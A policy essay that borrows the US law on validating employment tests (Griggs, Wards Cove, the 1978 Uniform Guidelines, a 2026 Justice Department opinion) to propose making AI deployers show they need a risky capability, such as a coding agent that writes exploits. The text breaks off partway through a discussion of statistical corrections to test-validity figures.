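# Requiring AI deployers to show that a risky capability is needed: lessons from the validation of employment tests

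## What would it mean to show that an AI capability is needed?

A need showing is evidence that an organisation cannot do a particular piece of work acceptably with an AI system that lacks some dangerous ability. Since 1971, US employment law has required employers to show that a hiring test relates to the job if the test excludes one group of applicants much more often than another. A similar duty for organisations that use AI would require them to explain why they want a system with the dangerous ability when one without it might be adequate.

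A hypothetical company that runs an online booking service wants a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code with little supervision, to maintain its software. Most of the work is routine: updating outside libraries, fixing bugs that customers report, and closing security holes. The strongest agent on the market does all of this well, but it can also write working attacks on the flaws it finds, whether in the company's code or anyone else's. Its developer also sells a version with a filter that stops it from writing attacks, but the company asks for the unfiltered version.

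The company is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the *developer* that built the model. The ability to write attacks is the *risky capability*, something the system can do that could cause serious harm. Maintaining the booking software is the *stated use*, the task or service the deployer says it wants the system for. The filtered version is a *restricted alternative*, an available system for the same use that lacks the risky capability or has it blocked.

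The company can argue that an engineer who watches an attack succeed before a repair and fail after it knows that the flaw was real and that the repair works. But engineers can often test a repair without a full attack, by checking that the program now rejects the input it wrongly accepted before. Somebody could test whether the difference between the two methods matters for a booking service.

Whether a filtered version can qualify depends on how the company words its stated use. The filtered version is a serious candidate if the company writes "maintain the booking software", but no filtered version can ever qualify if it adds "and demonstrate every flaw with a working attack". *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) addresses the same problem for firms whose automated decisions disadvantage some group. It proposes that such a firm should have to justify its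 own definition of good performance, so that it cannot rule out fairer models simply by how it sets the target.

### Safety, usefulness and need

People who argue about a system like the coding agent often treat three separate questions as one: whether it is safe enough, whether it is useful, and whether its stated use requires the risky capability.

Safety depends on how much risk remains once the agent is running. A developer may present a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptably low, of the kind that *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out for advanced AI. For misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to make the argument. The developer can show by testing that the model lacks the ability to do severe harm. If the model has that ability, the developer can show that monitoring and limits on access keep bad actors from using it. The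 booking company could support the second argument by letting only a few engineers use the agent and keeping it off outside networks. But that argument could succeed even if the company had no use for attack-writing, so it doesn't show that the capability is needed.

Usefulness is about how well the agent does the work. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, assess it using methods from the psychology of hiring and work. They listed 18 core cognitive capabilities, such as working memory, and used benchmark results to infer how strong six AI systems were in such capabilities. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each capability matters for their own work. Combining the AI systems' inferred strengths with the employees' ratings gives a suitability score, which an organisation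 can use to decide where a trial of AI looks promising.

A high suitability score is not evidence that a capability is needed. The employees' weights rank capabilities by their relative importance for a task, and Prunty and colleagues note that the resulting score does not test whether a system meets any minimum. Their method is also mainly useful for finding abilities that a task calls for and a system lacks. A deployer trying to show need would have to examine abilities the system already has that the task may not call for.

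Whether a capability is needed depends on the alternatives. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an article about choosing among tests of AI models, defines a test as necessary if no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome. By the same definition, the company needs its coding agent to be able to write attacks if no restricted alternative would maintain the booking software equally well.

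"As well" is a strict standard, though, and it favours the deployer. If the filtered version takes slightly longer over each repair, it is not as effective, and the company has shown need. The definition at the head of this section says "acceptably" instead, which leaves room to tell the company that it must accept a somewhat slower agent. No definition can settle how much slower, because that is a judgement about what the work is worth and how dangerous the capability is.

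The answers on safety, usefulness and need can differ for a single agent. A firm that sells penetration tests, in which specialists break into a client's systems with permission to find weak points, clearly needs an agent that can write attacks, but that need doesn't make the agent safe. The booking company might restrict its agent until hardly any risk remains and still have no need for it to write attacks.

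Usefulness and need are the easiest pair to confuse, because the strongest agent tends to be better at most tasks. Suppose the unfiltered agent closes more bug reports in a week than the filtered one. Its ability to write attacks may explain the gap, but the filter may also block harmless security work. In that case, the company has a reason to ask the developer for a better filter. If the restricted alternative is an older or smaller model, the gap may come from a difference in general coding skill. A fair comparison would hold everything constant except the risky capability.

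It is useful to ask about need even where the safety case looks good, because safety cases can be wrong. If the monitoring fails, the penetration-testing firm has at least taken the risk for something its work required, whereas the booking company may have taken it for a capability it didn't need.

### The precedent from hiring

US law has made a similar demand of employers for more than fifty years. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employment discrimination, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court applied it to tests that exclude Black applicants and have no proven relation to job performance, whatever the employer intended. The rule covers any selection test, meaning any exam, requirement or procedure that an employer uses to choose among applicants. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former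 chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, reduces the matter to one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer that hires only people at least six feet tall to work in its stockroom. The rule excludes far more women than men. The employer might defend it by arguing that workers have to reach the top shelves. The applicants might reply that a step stool would let shorter workers reach them.

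The stockroom's height requirement resembles the booking company's insistence on an agent that can write attacks. Each attribute helps with some of the organisation's work, but insisting on it burdens other people. A less harmful alternative may do the same work, such as a step stool in the stockroom or a filtered agent at the booking company.

An employer has to defend a test only when it has *adverse impact*, meaning that one group passes or is selected at a substantially lower rate than another. The EEOC (2024) uses the four-fifths guideline, from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, as a rough measure of "substantially". Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

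Suppose 200 men and 150 women take a test for warehouse jobs, and 120 of the men (60%) and 54 of the women (36%) pass. The women's pass rate is 0.60 times the men's (36 ÷ 60), which is below the four-fifths line of 0.80 and so is evidence of adverse impact. To reach that line, women would have to pass at 48% (0.80 × 60%), which is 72 women, 18 more than did.

Agencies can depart from the guideline in both directions. If four of five men pass and three of five women, the ratio is 0.75, but one more successful woman would erase the gap, and agencies may disregard a difference that rests on such small numbers. With 5,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 60% and 51%, the ratio is 0.85, which satisfies the guideline. But chance would almost never produce a gap that wide among so many people, and 450 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Agencies can treat such a difference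 as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. They may also infer adverse impact when an employer has not kept the data and has few workers from the group in question.

Software developers have sometimes mistaken the 80% figure for the law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticizes this mistake in research on fair algorithms, and points out that showing a large disparity is only the first step in a case. The employer can still try to justify the test.

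### The order of proof

In a dispute over a hiring test, the burden of proof (the duty to convince the court or lose) shifts between the applicants and the employer over three steps. According to the EEOC, the applicants must first prove, usually with statistics, that a particular test has a substantial adverse impact. They must also show that the test causes the difference, according to the Congressional Research Service; an imbalance in the workforce is not enough. The employer must then prove that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the applicants can still win by proving that a less harmful practice would meet the employer's need. HR-Guide's *EEO*, a reference page for personnel staff, explains that the employer must also have refused to adopt that practice.

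The table carries each step over to AI. It leaves open who should have to prove what.

| Step | Hiring test | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The test causes a substantially lower pass rate for one group. | The system has a capability that could cause serious harm. |
| Need | The test is job related and consistent with business necessity. | The deployer cannot carry out the stated use acceptably without the capability. |
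| Less harmful alternative | Another procedure would meet the employer's need with less adverse impact. | A particular restricted alternative would do the same work acceptably. |

Requiring a showing of harm first limits the duty to justify. Under this rule, an employer does not have to justify a test that men and women pass at similar rates, and by the same logic a deployer would not have to justify an agent's ability to rename files. AI has no pass rates to compare at this step. The most likely substitute is a dangerous-capability evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks that measure the skills needed for severe misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses such evaluations to support the claim that a model is unable to do harm. Here, a strong result would require the deployer to justify the capability, as a failed four-fifths comparison requires an employer to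 justify a test, but it would not decide the outcome.

The comparison with hiring cases is weaker at the other two steps. An employer can meet its burden with a job-related test even if a better test exists, because the applicants have to find the better one. A deployer cannot show need in that way, because saying that the work cannot go ahead acceptably without attack-writing involves a claim about the alternatives. The booking company would therefore have to try at least one of them. A challenger would then have to name an alternative that the company overlooked or tested badly.

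Hiring practice already goes partway in this direction. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer that has to validate a test (gather evidence that its scores support conclusions about job performance) should also look into suitable alternatives in the same study. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. In lending, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, regulators may go further and ask for evidence that a lender's model is the least discriminatory of those that provide sufficient value.

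### An analogy to a contested law

The lessons from employment testing apply to AI capabilities only by analogy. Title VII protects workers and job applicants from discrimination and does not govern a company's choice of coding agent. The harms also differ, because a court can count the people a hiring test has already turned away, while the outsiders put at risk by an agent that can write attacks may never be harmed.

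No author appears to have fully developed business necessity as a model for justifying a dangerous AI capability. Burrows and *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* apply the law to AI that makes or informs decisions about people, where the harm is still discrimination. Prunty and colleagues borrow from hiring methods to measure usefulness. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) comes closer to addressing need. It would have providers of high-risk AI define the problem, explain why AI is the best solution and compare existing practice before they write down an intended use. But that only justifies having an AI system, so a company could pass with either the filtered or the unfiltered agent. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) propose a comparable burden of proof, "unlawfulness by default", under which some developers would have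 to demonstrate before deployment that their systems are secure, accurate and appropriate, among other things.

The hiring rule itself is contested in the United States. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics say it burdens decision-makers who may not know in advance which policies will have a disparate impact. A deployer would have less cause for that complaint if the developer had already tested for the risky capability and published the result. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion against the doctrine (Zheliabovskii 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). The EEOC has since moved to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths figure, and, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, has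 sent the proposal to the White House for review.

None of these steps repeals the statute. Congress wrote the order of proof into Title VII in 1991, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 order leaves private parties free to sue. Even if the courts eventually side with the Justice Department, the decided cases would still show what happened when judges made organisations prove they needed what they had asked for. The Department's objection concerns equal protection and race-conscious decisions by employers, which have no counterpart in a dispute over software that writes attacks.

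## What have employers had to prove?

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case that created the employer's duty to justify a test, arose at a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 the company let Black employees work only in its labour department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. It had required a high-school diploma for the other departments since 1955. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require passing scores on two general tests, one of intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension.

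The company had not studied whether its diploma and test requirements predicted good work at the station. A vice-president testified that managers expected the requirements to raise the overall quality of the workforce. But white employees hired before 1955 without diplomas were still performing well and winning promotion. The requirements also excluded Black applicants at a far higher rate than white applicants. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, against 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included both of Duke Power's.

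The lower courts found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but still ruled for the workers, because it read Title VII as covering the consequences of a hiring practice as well as the motive. The company's defence resembles that of a deployer that chooses the strongest coding agent because stronger agents generally do better work. The justices wanted evidence about particular jobs, and wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

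The Court put the burden of proof on the employer but described what the employer had to prove in two ways. It called "business necessity" the touchstone, then in the next sentence asked only whether the requirement was "related to job performance". A requirement can relate to performance without being necessary for it, and judges and officials have argued ever since about which phrase sets the standard.

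### Albemarle, Dothard and the Uniform Guidelines

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court held that an employer must show, "by professionally acceptable methods", that a test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". It took the second phrase from guidelines that the EEOC had issued in 1970. The employer, a paper mill, had required general ability tests for its skilled jobs, and the study it produced shortly before trial was too flawed to justify them. The Court also described the last step in the order of proof, in which applicants can point to a less harmful alternative.

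In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama had used height and weight as a proxy for the strength it wanted in prison guards. It hired only applicants who were at least five feet two inches tall and weighed at least 120 pounds, which ruled out about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. The state argued that guards need strength and that bigger people are stronger, but it offered no evidence of how much strength the job required or how well height and weight predicted strength. The Court replied that if the job called for strength, Alabama could achieve its purpose by "adopting and validating a test for applicants that measures strength directly".

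By the same reasoning, the booking company would have to compare agents on how well they confirm repairs, the ability it wants, rather than on how well they write attacks.

The Court worded the standard most strictly in a footnote in *Dothard*, where it held that a practice that disproportionately excludes one group must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance". Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Court was far more lenient. The transit authority refused to employ anyone taking methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, even in jobs that posed no particular danger. The majority thought the statistical case against the rule was weak. It added that the rule would be lawful anyway because it significantly served safety and efficiency, even if those goals did not require it.

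Between these two decisions, four federal agencies (the EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission) jointly issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the Guidelines, using a procedure with adverse impact counts as discrimination "unless the procedure has been validated in accordance with these guidelines". This is more specific than anything in *Griggs*, since the employer needs a study of a prescribed kind, with prescribed records, rather than just a plausible account of why the test makes sense.

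When a procedure has no adverse impact, the version of the Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) only encourages employers to make sure it is valid. The Guidelines also lack the force of a statute. They set out how the agencies interpret and enforce Title VII, and judges decide how much weight to give them.

### Wards Cove and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The Supreme Court lightened the employer's burden in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Line workers at Alaskan salmon canneries based their case on a racial disparity: nonwhite workers held most of the jobs on the canning lines, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this disparity alone was not enough, because an employer that had to defend every imbalance in its workforce might resort to racial quotas. Workers had to identify the particular practice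 that caused the disparity.

The majority then held that a practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way", but did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable" to the business, a standard that the majority thought "almost impossible for most employers to meet". The employer also now had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, rather than convince the court of it. The workers had to persuade the court that the justification failed.

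The difference matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the employer that wants stockroom workers six feet tall has a manager testify about high shelves, and the applicants have an expert testify about step stools. If the judge cannot decide between them, the side with the burden of persuasion loses, which under *Wards Cove* is the applicants.

In 1990, Congress passed a bill to reverse the decision. For hiring and promotion, the bill would have defined business necessity as a significant relationship to successful performance of the job. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, arguing that it would lead employers to adopt quotas, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

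The compromise, the Civil Rights Act of 1991, now requires an employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The Act defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. Workers must still identify the practice that harms them, but they may challenge the whole decision process if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

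Congress did not define business necessity. The Act's statement of purposes says that it codifies the concept as the Supreme Court had used it in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but those decisions set different standards. Under *Dothard*, a court asks whether the job can be done safely and efficiently without the requirement, while under *Beazer* it asks whether the requirement helps. Lower courts have divided over which standard to apply, most sharply in *Lanning v. SEPTA*, a dispute over a running test for transit police.

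Applicants have usually lost these cases. *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), by the law professor Michael Selmi, examined reported federal decisions and found that applicants and workers won roughly a quarter of the cases in trial courts and a fifth of those on appeal. Selmi concluded that the disparate impact doctrine had achieved little outside challenges to written tests.

Selmi's figures are two decades old and only roughly indicate how often employers prove necessity. Applicants who cannot establish adverse impact lose before the employer has to justify anything. Cases that settle leave no reported decision, and employers with indefensible tests have the most reason to settle. Still, the figures suggest that courts have not treated the employer's burden as almost impossible to meet. The *Wards Cove* majority had described a requirement that a practice be essential in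 those terms.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, set out the Justice Department's reading of business necessity in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked the Office in February whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The Office answered that they are not.

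The Office's argument begins with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which bars the government from discriminating by race and from pressing private parties to do so. According to the Office, nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another, so an employer that may have to justify these differences is under pressure to eliminate them by considering race in hiring.

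The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, then discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit.

The Office concludes that disparate impact can survive only as a means of detecting hidden intent. It cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It also cites the doctrine's origins, noting that as early as 1968 an EEOC official wrote that the agency treated criteria with a "demonstrable racial effect" as unlawful unless the employer had a clear and convincing business motive. In the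 Office's view, Congress had written no such rule in 1964.

To avoid finding Title VII unconstitutional, the Office reads it narrowly. Under this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job related, and an employer can be liable only for a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness". Applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, both when they file suit and at trial.

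Applicants must also prove that an available alternative would have less disparate impact and, taking cost into account, would serve the employer's purpose equally well. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's assessment stands. In the stockroom case, applicants who proposed a step stool might win under the older decisions but could lose here if the employer plausibly argued that climbing it slows the work.

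Under the standard of "rational, convenient, or helpful", a capability counts as needed if it is merely useful. The booking company would meet this standard if one engineer testified that watching an attack fail after a repair is a convenient way to check the repair. The company would not have to try the filtered agent. A challenger would have to compare the filtered agent with the unfiltered one and show that it was just as good and no more expensive.

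The Office is pointing to a real problem. New Haven threw out a test because of its racial results, and the Supreme Court warned in 2015, in a housing case called *Inclusive Communities*, that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could lead to quotas. Congress also left the Office room to interpret "business necessity" by not defining it. Selmi's figures weaken the claim that employers have to hire by race to avoid legal trouble, but they don't disprove it, because an employer may change its hiring to avoid the cost of a suit it would probably win.

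The reading is harder to reconcile with the Act and the earlier cases. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court struck down two of the requirements that the Office presumes to be job related, the diploma and the general aptitude test. The Office attributes that result to the serious risk of deliberate discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs and then introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court wrote in *Griggs* that the absence of discriminatory intent does not excuse a practice that the employer cannot justify.

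A presumption that tests are job related is also hard to reconcile with a statute that requires employers to "demonstrate" that they are. And the Office's standard is more lenient than the one in *Wards Cove*, where the majority said that an insubstantial justification would not be enough. Congress passed the 1991 Act to undo much of that decision.

The Office bases its definition of "necessary" partly on two decisions that don't concern employment: *McCulloch v. Maryland*, an 1819 decision about the powers of Congress, and a 2018 decision about funding for the defence of prisoners facing execution. It cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, quoting a 1988 opinion that only four justices joined. But the 1991 Act directs courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*.

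Former EEOC leaders have made related objections, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises. They criticise the Office for relying on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, while ignoring how the majority reconciled the two halves of Title VII. They also argue that the presumption in favour of employers contradicts the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents.

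The Office concludes that the validation rules in the 1978 Guidelines are unlawful. By its count, the Guidelines class 34 items as "essential" in the report of a validation study that correlates test scores with job performance, 19 for one that compares the content of the test with the content of the job, and 25 for one that measures an underlying trait. The Office argues that few employers can understand such rules, that the studies are expensive, and that employers then have to litigate over whether a study was good enough.

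The Office gives little weight to the exemption for tests without adverse impact. It argues that virtually no practice qualifies, and that an employer often cannot know whether a test does until it has analysed the results by race and sex. Its objection to the paperwork does not depend on the Constitution, and anyone who drafts a duty to show need for an AI capability would face a similar objection. Whether the constitutional objection is relevant to AI depends on who has to prove need.

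### What has changed since the opinion

The opinion is not a court ruling, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green describes it as binding only on the EEOC, which asked for it. Other agencies have acted on it, however. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed all references to the Guidelines from its rules on federal hiring. Federal hiring practices must still be job related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, but agencies no longer have to follow the Guidelines' methods. Another law firm, NT Lakis, says OPM's change has little effect on private employers for now because the EEOC has its own copy of the Guidelines.

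The EEOC plans to withdraw that copy. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes two separate proceedings, one for the Guidelines' interpretation of the law and one for the records employers must keep. The EEOC listed the first as ready for a final rule although it had never published a proposal, and Seyfarth found no explanation in the agency's entries. The White House received the EEOC's rescission and one from the Justice Department on 16 October 2026. The government's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, still showed both as pending later that month.

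The status of employers' record-keeping duties has been confusing this year. On 24 June, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House office that reviews regulations extended its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers. In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending a separate report, in use since 1966, in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and type of job. The agency argued that the data are "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

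Without such records of how many women or Black candidates passed, applicants will rarely be able to show adverse impact, whatever standard of necessity the courts apply. Kalpana Kotagal, an EEOC commissioner, made a similar point when the agency voted, listing disparate-impact analyses and validation studies among the uses for such data, according to Seyfarth.

The EEOC has also stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine itself. Epstein Becker Green reports that the agency dropped its pending disparate-impact cases within about a month of the President's April 2025 order and cut off funding to state agencies for such claims. In October 2026 the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, but noted that employers could keep lawful practices they had adopted because of it.

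Workers can still sue in federal court, and Epstein Becker Green notes that many states have similar laws. New York and New Jersey expanded theirs in December 2025, citing the President's order as a reason. No court had considered the Justice Department's interpretation when the firm wrote in the summer of 2026. Judges do not have to defer to it, and the Office itself cites *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes for themselves.

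Employment specialists quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep checking their tests for adverse impact and validating them. Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the detailed instructions for doing so, but it would not overrule *Albemarle*. An employer in a private suit would still have to meet the Supreme Court's requirement to show, by professionally acceptable methods, that its test predicts or correlates with important parts of the work.

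## How is a hiring test validated, and how well do the results hold up?

The "professionally acceptable methods" that the Supreme Court required in *Albemarle* come from industrial-organisational psychology, the study of people at work. The 1978 Guidelines turn those methods into rules. An employer that follows them gathers evidence that higher scorers do the job better, or that the test is a fair sample of the job.

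Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example is hiring people to load mixed orders onto pallets, and it gives applicants a written test of spatial ability in which they work out how shapes fit together.

### Three kinds of evidence

*Content evidence* shows that a test is a representative sample of the work. The warehouse could obtain it by replacing the written test with a trial in which each applicant loads a pallet, using the boxes and equipment loaders use every day. Under the Guidelines, this evidence is acceptable if the setting and difficulty of the test closely match those of the job. It is not acceptable for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, personality or leadership. Spatial ability is also excluded, so the warehouse cannot defend its written test this way. An employer also cannot use content evidence for skills it expects new workers to learn on the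 job.

*Criterion-related evidence* shows that test scores rise and fall with a measure of job performance, which psychologists call the criterion. The warehouse could compare its loaders' scores on the written test with the share of their pallets that arrive intact. This evidence is acceptable for tests of both traits and skills, but a meaningful study needs an unbiased measure of performance, a wide enough spread of scores and enough workers (a dozen loaders would be too few).

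*Construct evidence* concerns the trait (the "construct") that a test is meant to measure. The warehouse would have to show that its test measures spatial ability and that spatial ability matters for loading pallets well. Showing the second normally takes at least one criterion-related study, so this approach adds work. The Guidelines call the effort "extensive and arduous".

The standard for content evidence comes closest to requiring proof that a skill is needed. An employer that uses this kind of evidence to justify testing for a skill has to show that the skill is "a necessary prerequisite" to important parts of the job. With criterion-related evidence, it only has to show that people who score higher tend to perform better. Under the first standard, the booking company would have to show that a coding agent cannot confirm repairs properly unless it can write attacks. Under the second,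 it could show that agents that are better at writing attacks also tend to confirm repairs better.

### From job analysis to cutoff

A criterion-related study starts with a job analysis, a detailed statement of what workers do and which parts of the work matter most. An analyst might watch the loaders, interview their supervisors and record how often each task is done, how hard it is and how serious a mistake would be. The employer can skip the full analysis if it measures performance by something like output, errors or absence and can show why that measure matters to its business.

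The analysis guides the choice of criterion. If badly stacked pallets topple and injure people, the share that arrive intact is a better criterion than loading speed. Few jobs produce a count like this, so most studies use supervisors' ratings. Ratings can reflect a supervisor's prejudices, so the employer has to write the forms and instructions with that in mind. The employer also has to keep the test scores from affecting the ratings. A supervisor who knows that a loader did well on the test may rate that loader's work more highly. The test will then appear to predict performance when its score has only influenced the rating.

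The employer next needs a sample of people with both a test score and a performance record. In a *predictive* study, it tests applicants, hires some of them and measures their performance later. In a *concurrent* study, it tests its current workers and measures their performance at about the same time. Roughly 80% of the research uses the concurrent design, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). This design is quicker, but current workers may try less hard than applicants and have less reason to fake good answers. They may also have learned on the job what the test is meant to measure.

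In either design, the sample should resemble the people who normally apply for the job, including in race and sex. A large employer should also check the test for unfairness, which in the Guidelines means that one group scores lower on the test without performing worse at work.

The analyst then calculates the correlation between scores and performance. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the test predicts performance perfectly. The Guidelines generally treat a test as related to performance if chance alone would produce a correlation that strong at most one time in twenty. Whether a correlation passes depends heavily on sample size. A correlation of 0.25 just passes with 63 workers, but with 1,000 workers even a correlation of 0.07 passes, though it is of almost no practical use.

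The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but agencies look closely at an employer whose test has a large adverse impact and is supported only by a weak correlation from a large sample. An employer that tries many tests and keeps only those that pass should repeat the study on new people, because about one useless test in twenty will pass by luck.

Finally, the employer decides how to use the scores. A cutoff should normally reflect what the employer expects of an acceptably proficient worker. If most of the warehouse's satisfactory loaders score between 60 and 75, a cutoff of 85 would exclude people who could do the job. If hiring from the top score down has a greater adverse impact than using a cutoff, it requires more evidence, because the employer is assuming that a score of 95 predicts better work than a score of 90.

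The employer has to document all of this. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items for criterion-related evidence, 19 for content and 25 for construct. A construct study requires more than those 25 items, because the employer must also document the criterion-related study behind its claim. If an essential item is missing, the agencies treat the report as incomplete unless the employer shows that it could not obtain the information or that the item is irrelevant.

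Some essential items in a validation report are trivial, such as a contact person's telephone number, but others are very important. All three kinds of report must describe the alternative procedures the employer investigated, how it investigated them and what it concluded. Employers with 100 or fewer workers can keep much simpler records. A validation study has no fixed expiry date, but changes in the job or the labour market can make it outdated.

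### Correcting the correlation

The correlation in a study usually understates how well the test would predict the performance of applicants. Psychologists make two standard corrections.

One correction adjusts for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors often rate the same loader differently, and these differences hide part of the relationship between test scores and actual performance. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the correlation between different supervisors' ratings of the same workers. If the warehouse finds a correlation of 0.25 using ratings with a reliability of 0.52, the corrected correlation is 0.25 ÷ √0.52, or about 0.35.

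The other correction adjusts for applicants missing from the data. If the warehouse hired mainly high scorers, its loaders' scores lie close together, and the low scorers who might have loaded pallets badly were never hired. Psychologists call this range restriction. They measure it by dividing the standard deviation (spread) of workers' scores by that of applicants' scores, so a ratio of 1 means no restriction.

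Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, give the usual formula. If *r* is the correlation before this correction and *U* is the applicants' spread divided by the workers' spread, then:

corrected correlation = *rU* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

If the loaders' scores are 0.67 times as spread out as the applicants', *U* is 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.493, and the correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.48. If they are 0.90 times as spread out, it rises only to 0.38. The loaders, scores and ratings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the warehouse assumes about the applicants.

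The formula applies to an employer that hired on this test alone, which Sackett and colleagues say is exceedingly rare. Other versions cover employers that also used interviews or references. Analysts correct for reliability first because they usually estimate reliability from ratings of people the employer has already hired. Under the Guidelines, an employer that reports corrected figures must explain the corrections and show the uncorrected correlations.

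### The dispute over ability tests

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter used decades of validation studies to compare hiring methods, in a paper since cited more than 6,500 times. Tests of general mental ability, which measure broad reasoning and learning ability, had a corrected correlation with job performance of 0.51. So did structured interviews, in which interviewers use standard questions and scoring. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues recalculated the figures and got lower values for most of them.

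| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Level exceeded in about 90% of settings (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means about 67% of applicants with above-average scores would be above-average workers. At 0.31 the share is about 60%, and with a useless test it would be 50%.

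The correction for range restriction accounts for much of the fall in the figure for ability tests. Researchers normally need a predictive study to compare how much scores vary among applicants and among the people hired. Earlier researchers took the average ratio of the two spreads from such studies and applied it to all the others. But in a concurrent study, the employer has usually hired its workers by some other method, so their scores on the new test may be nearly as varied as those of applicants.

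Sackett and colleagues calculate that range restriction has a sizeable effect in a concurrent study only if the old hiring method and the new test correlate at about 0.70 or more, but different hiring methods almost always correlate at less than 0.50. Where they had no sound basis for estimating the ratio, they made no correction for range restriction, because they thought it better to underestimate a test's validity than to overstate it. They also used a reliability of 0.60. With that reliability and no correction for range restriction, the warehouse would report 0.32 instead of 0.48 from the same observed correlation of 0.25.

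#### The critics' case

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object to what they see as a blanket rule against correcting concurrent studies. They argue that restriction varies with the type of test. The average spread ratio is around 0.70 for ability tests and 0.90 for personality tests, and they consider even the restriction at 0.90 too large to ignore. A concurrent study contains no applicants, so an employer that waits for data on its own applicants will never make the correction. They would instead estimate the applicants' spread from national figures, reduced somewhat because people who apply for the same job tend to resemble each other.

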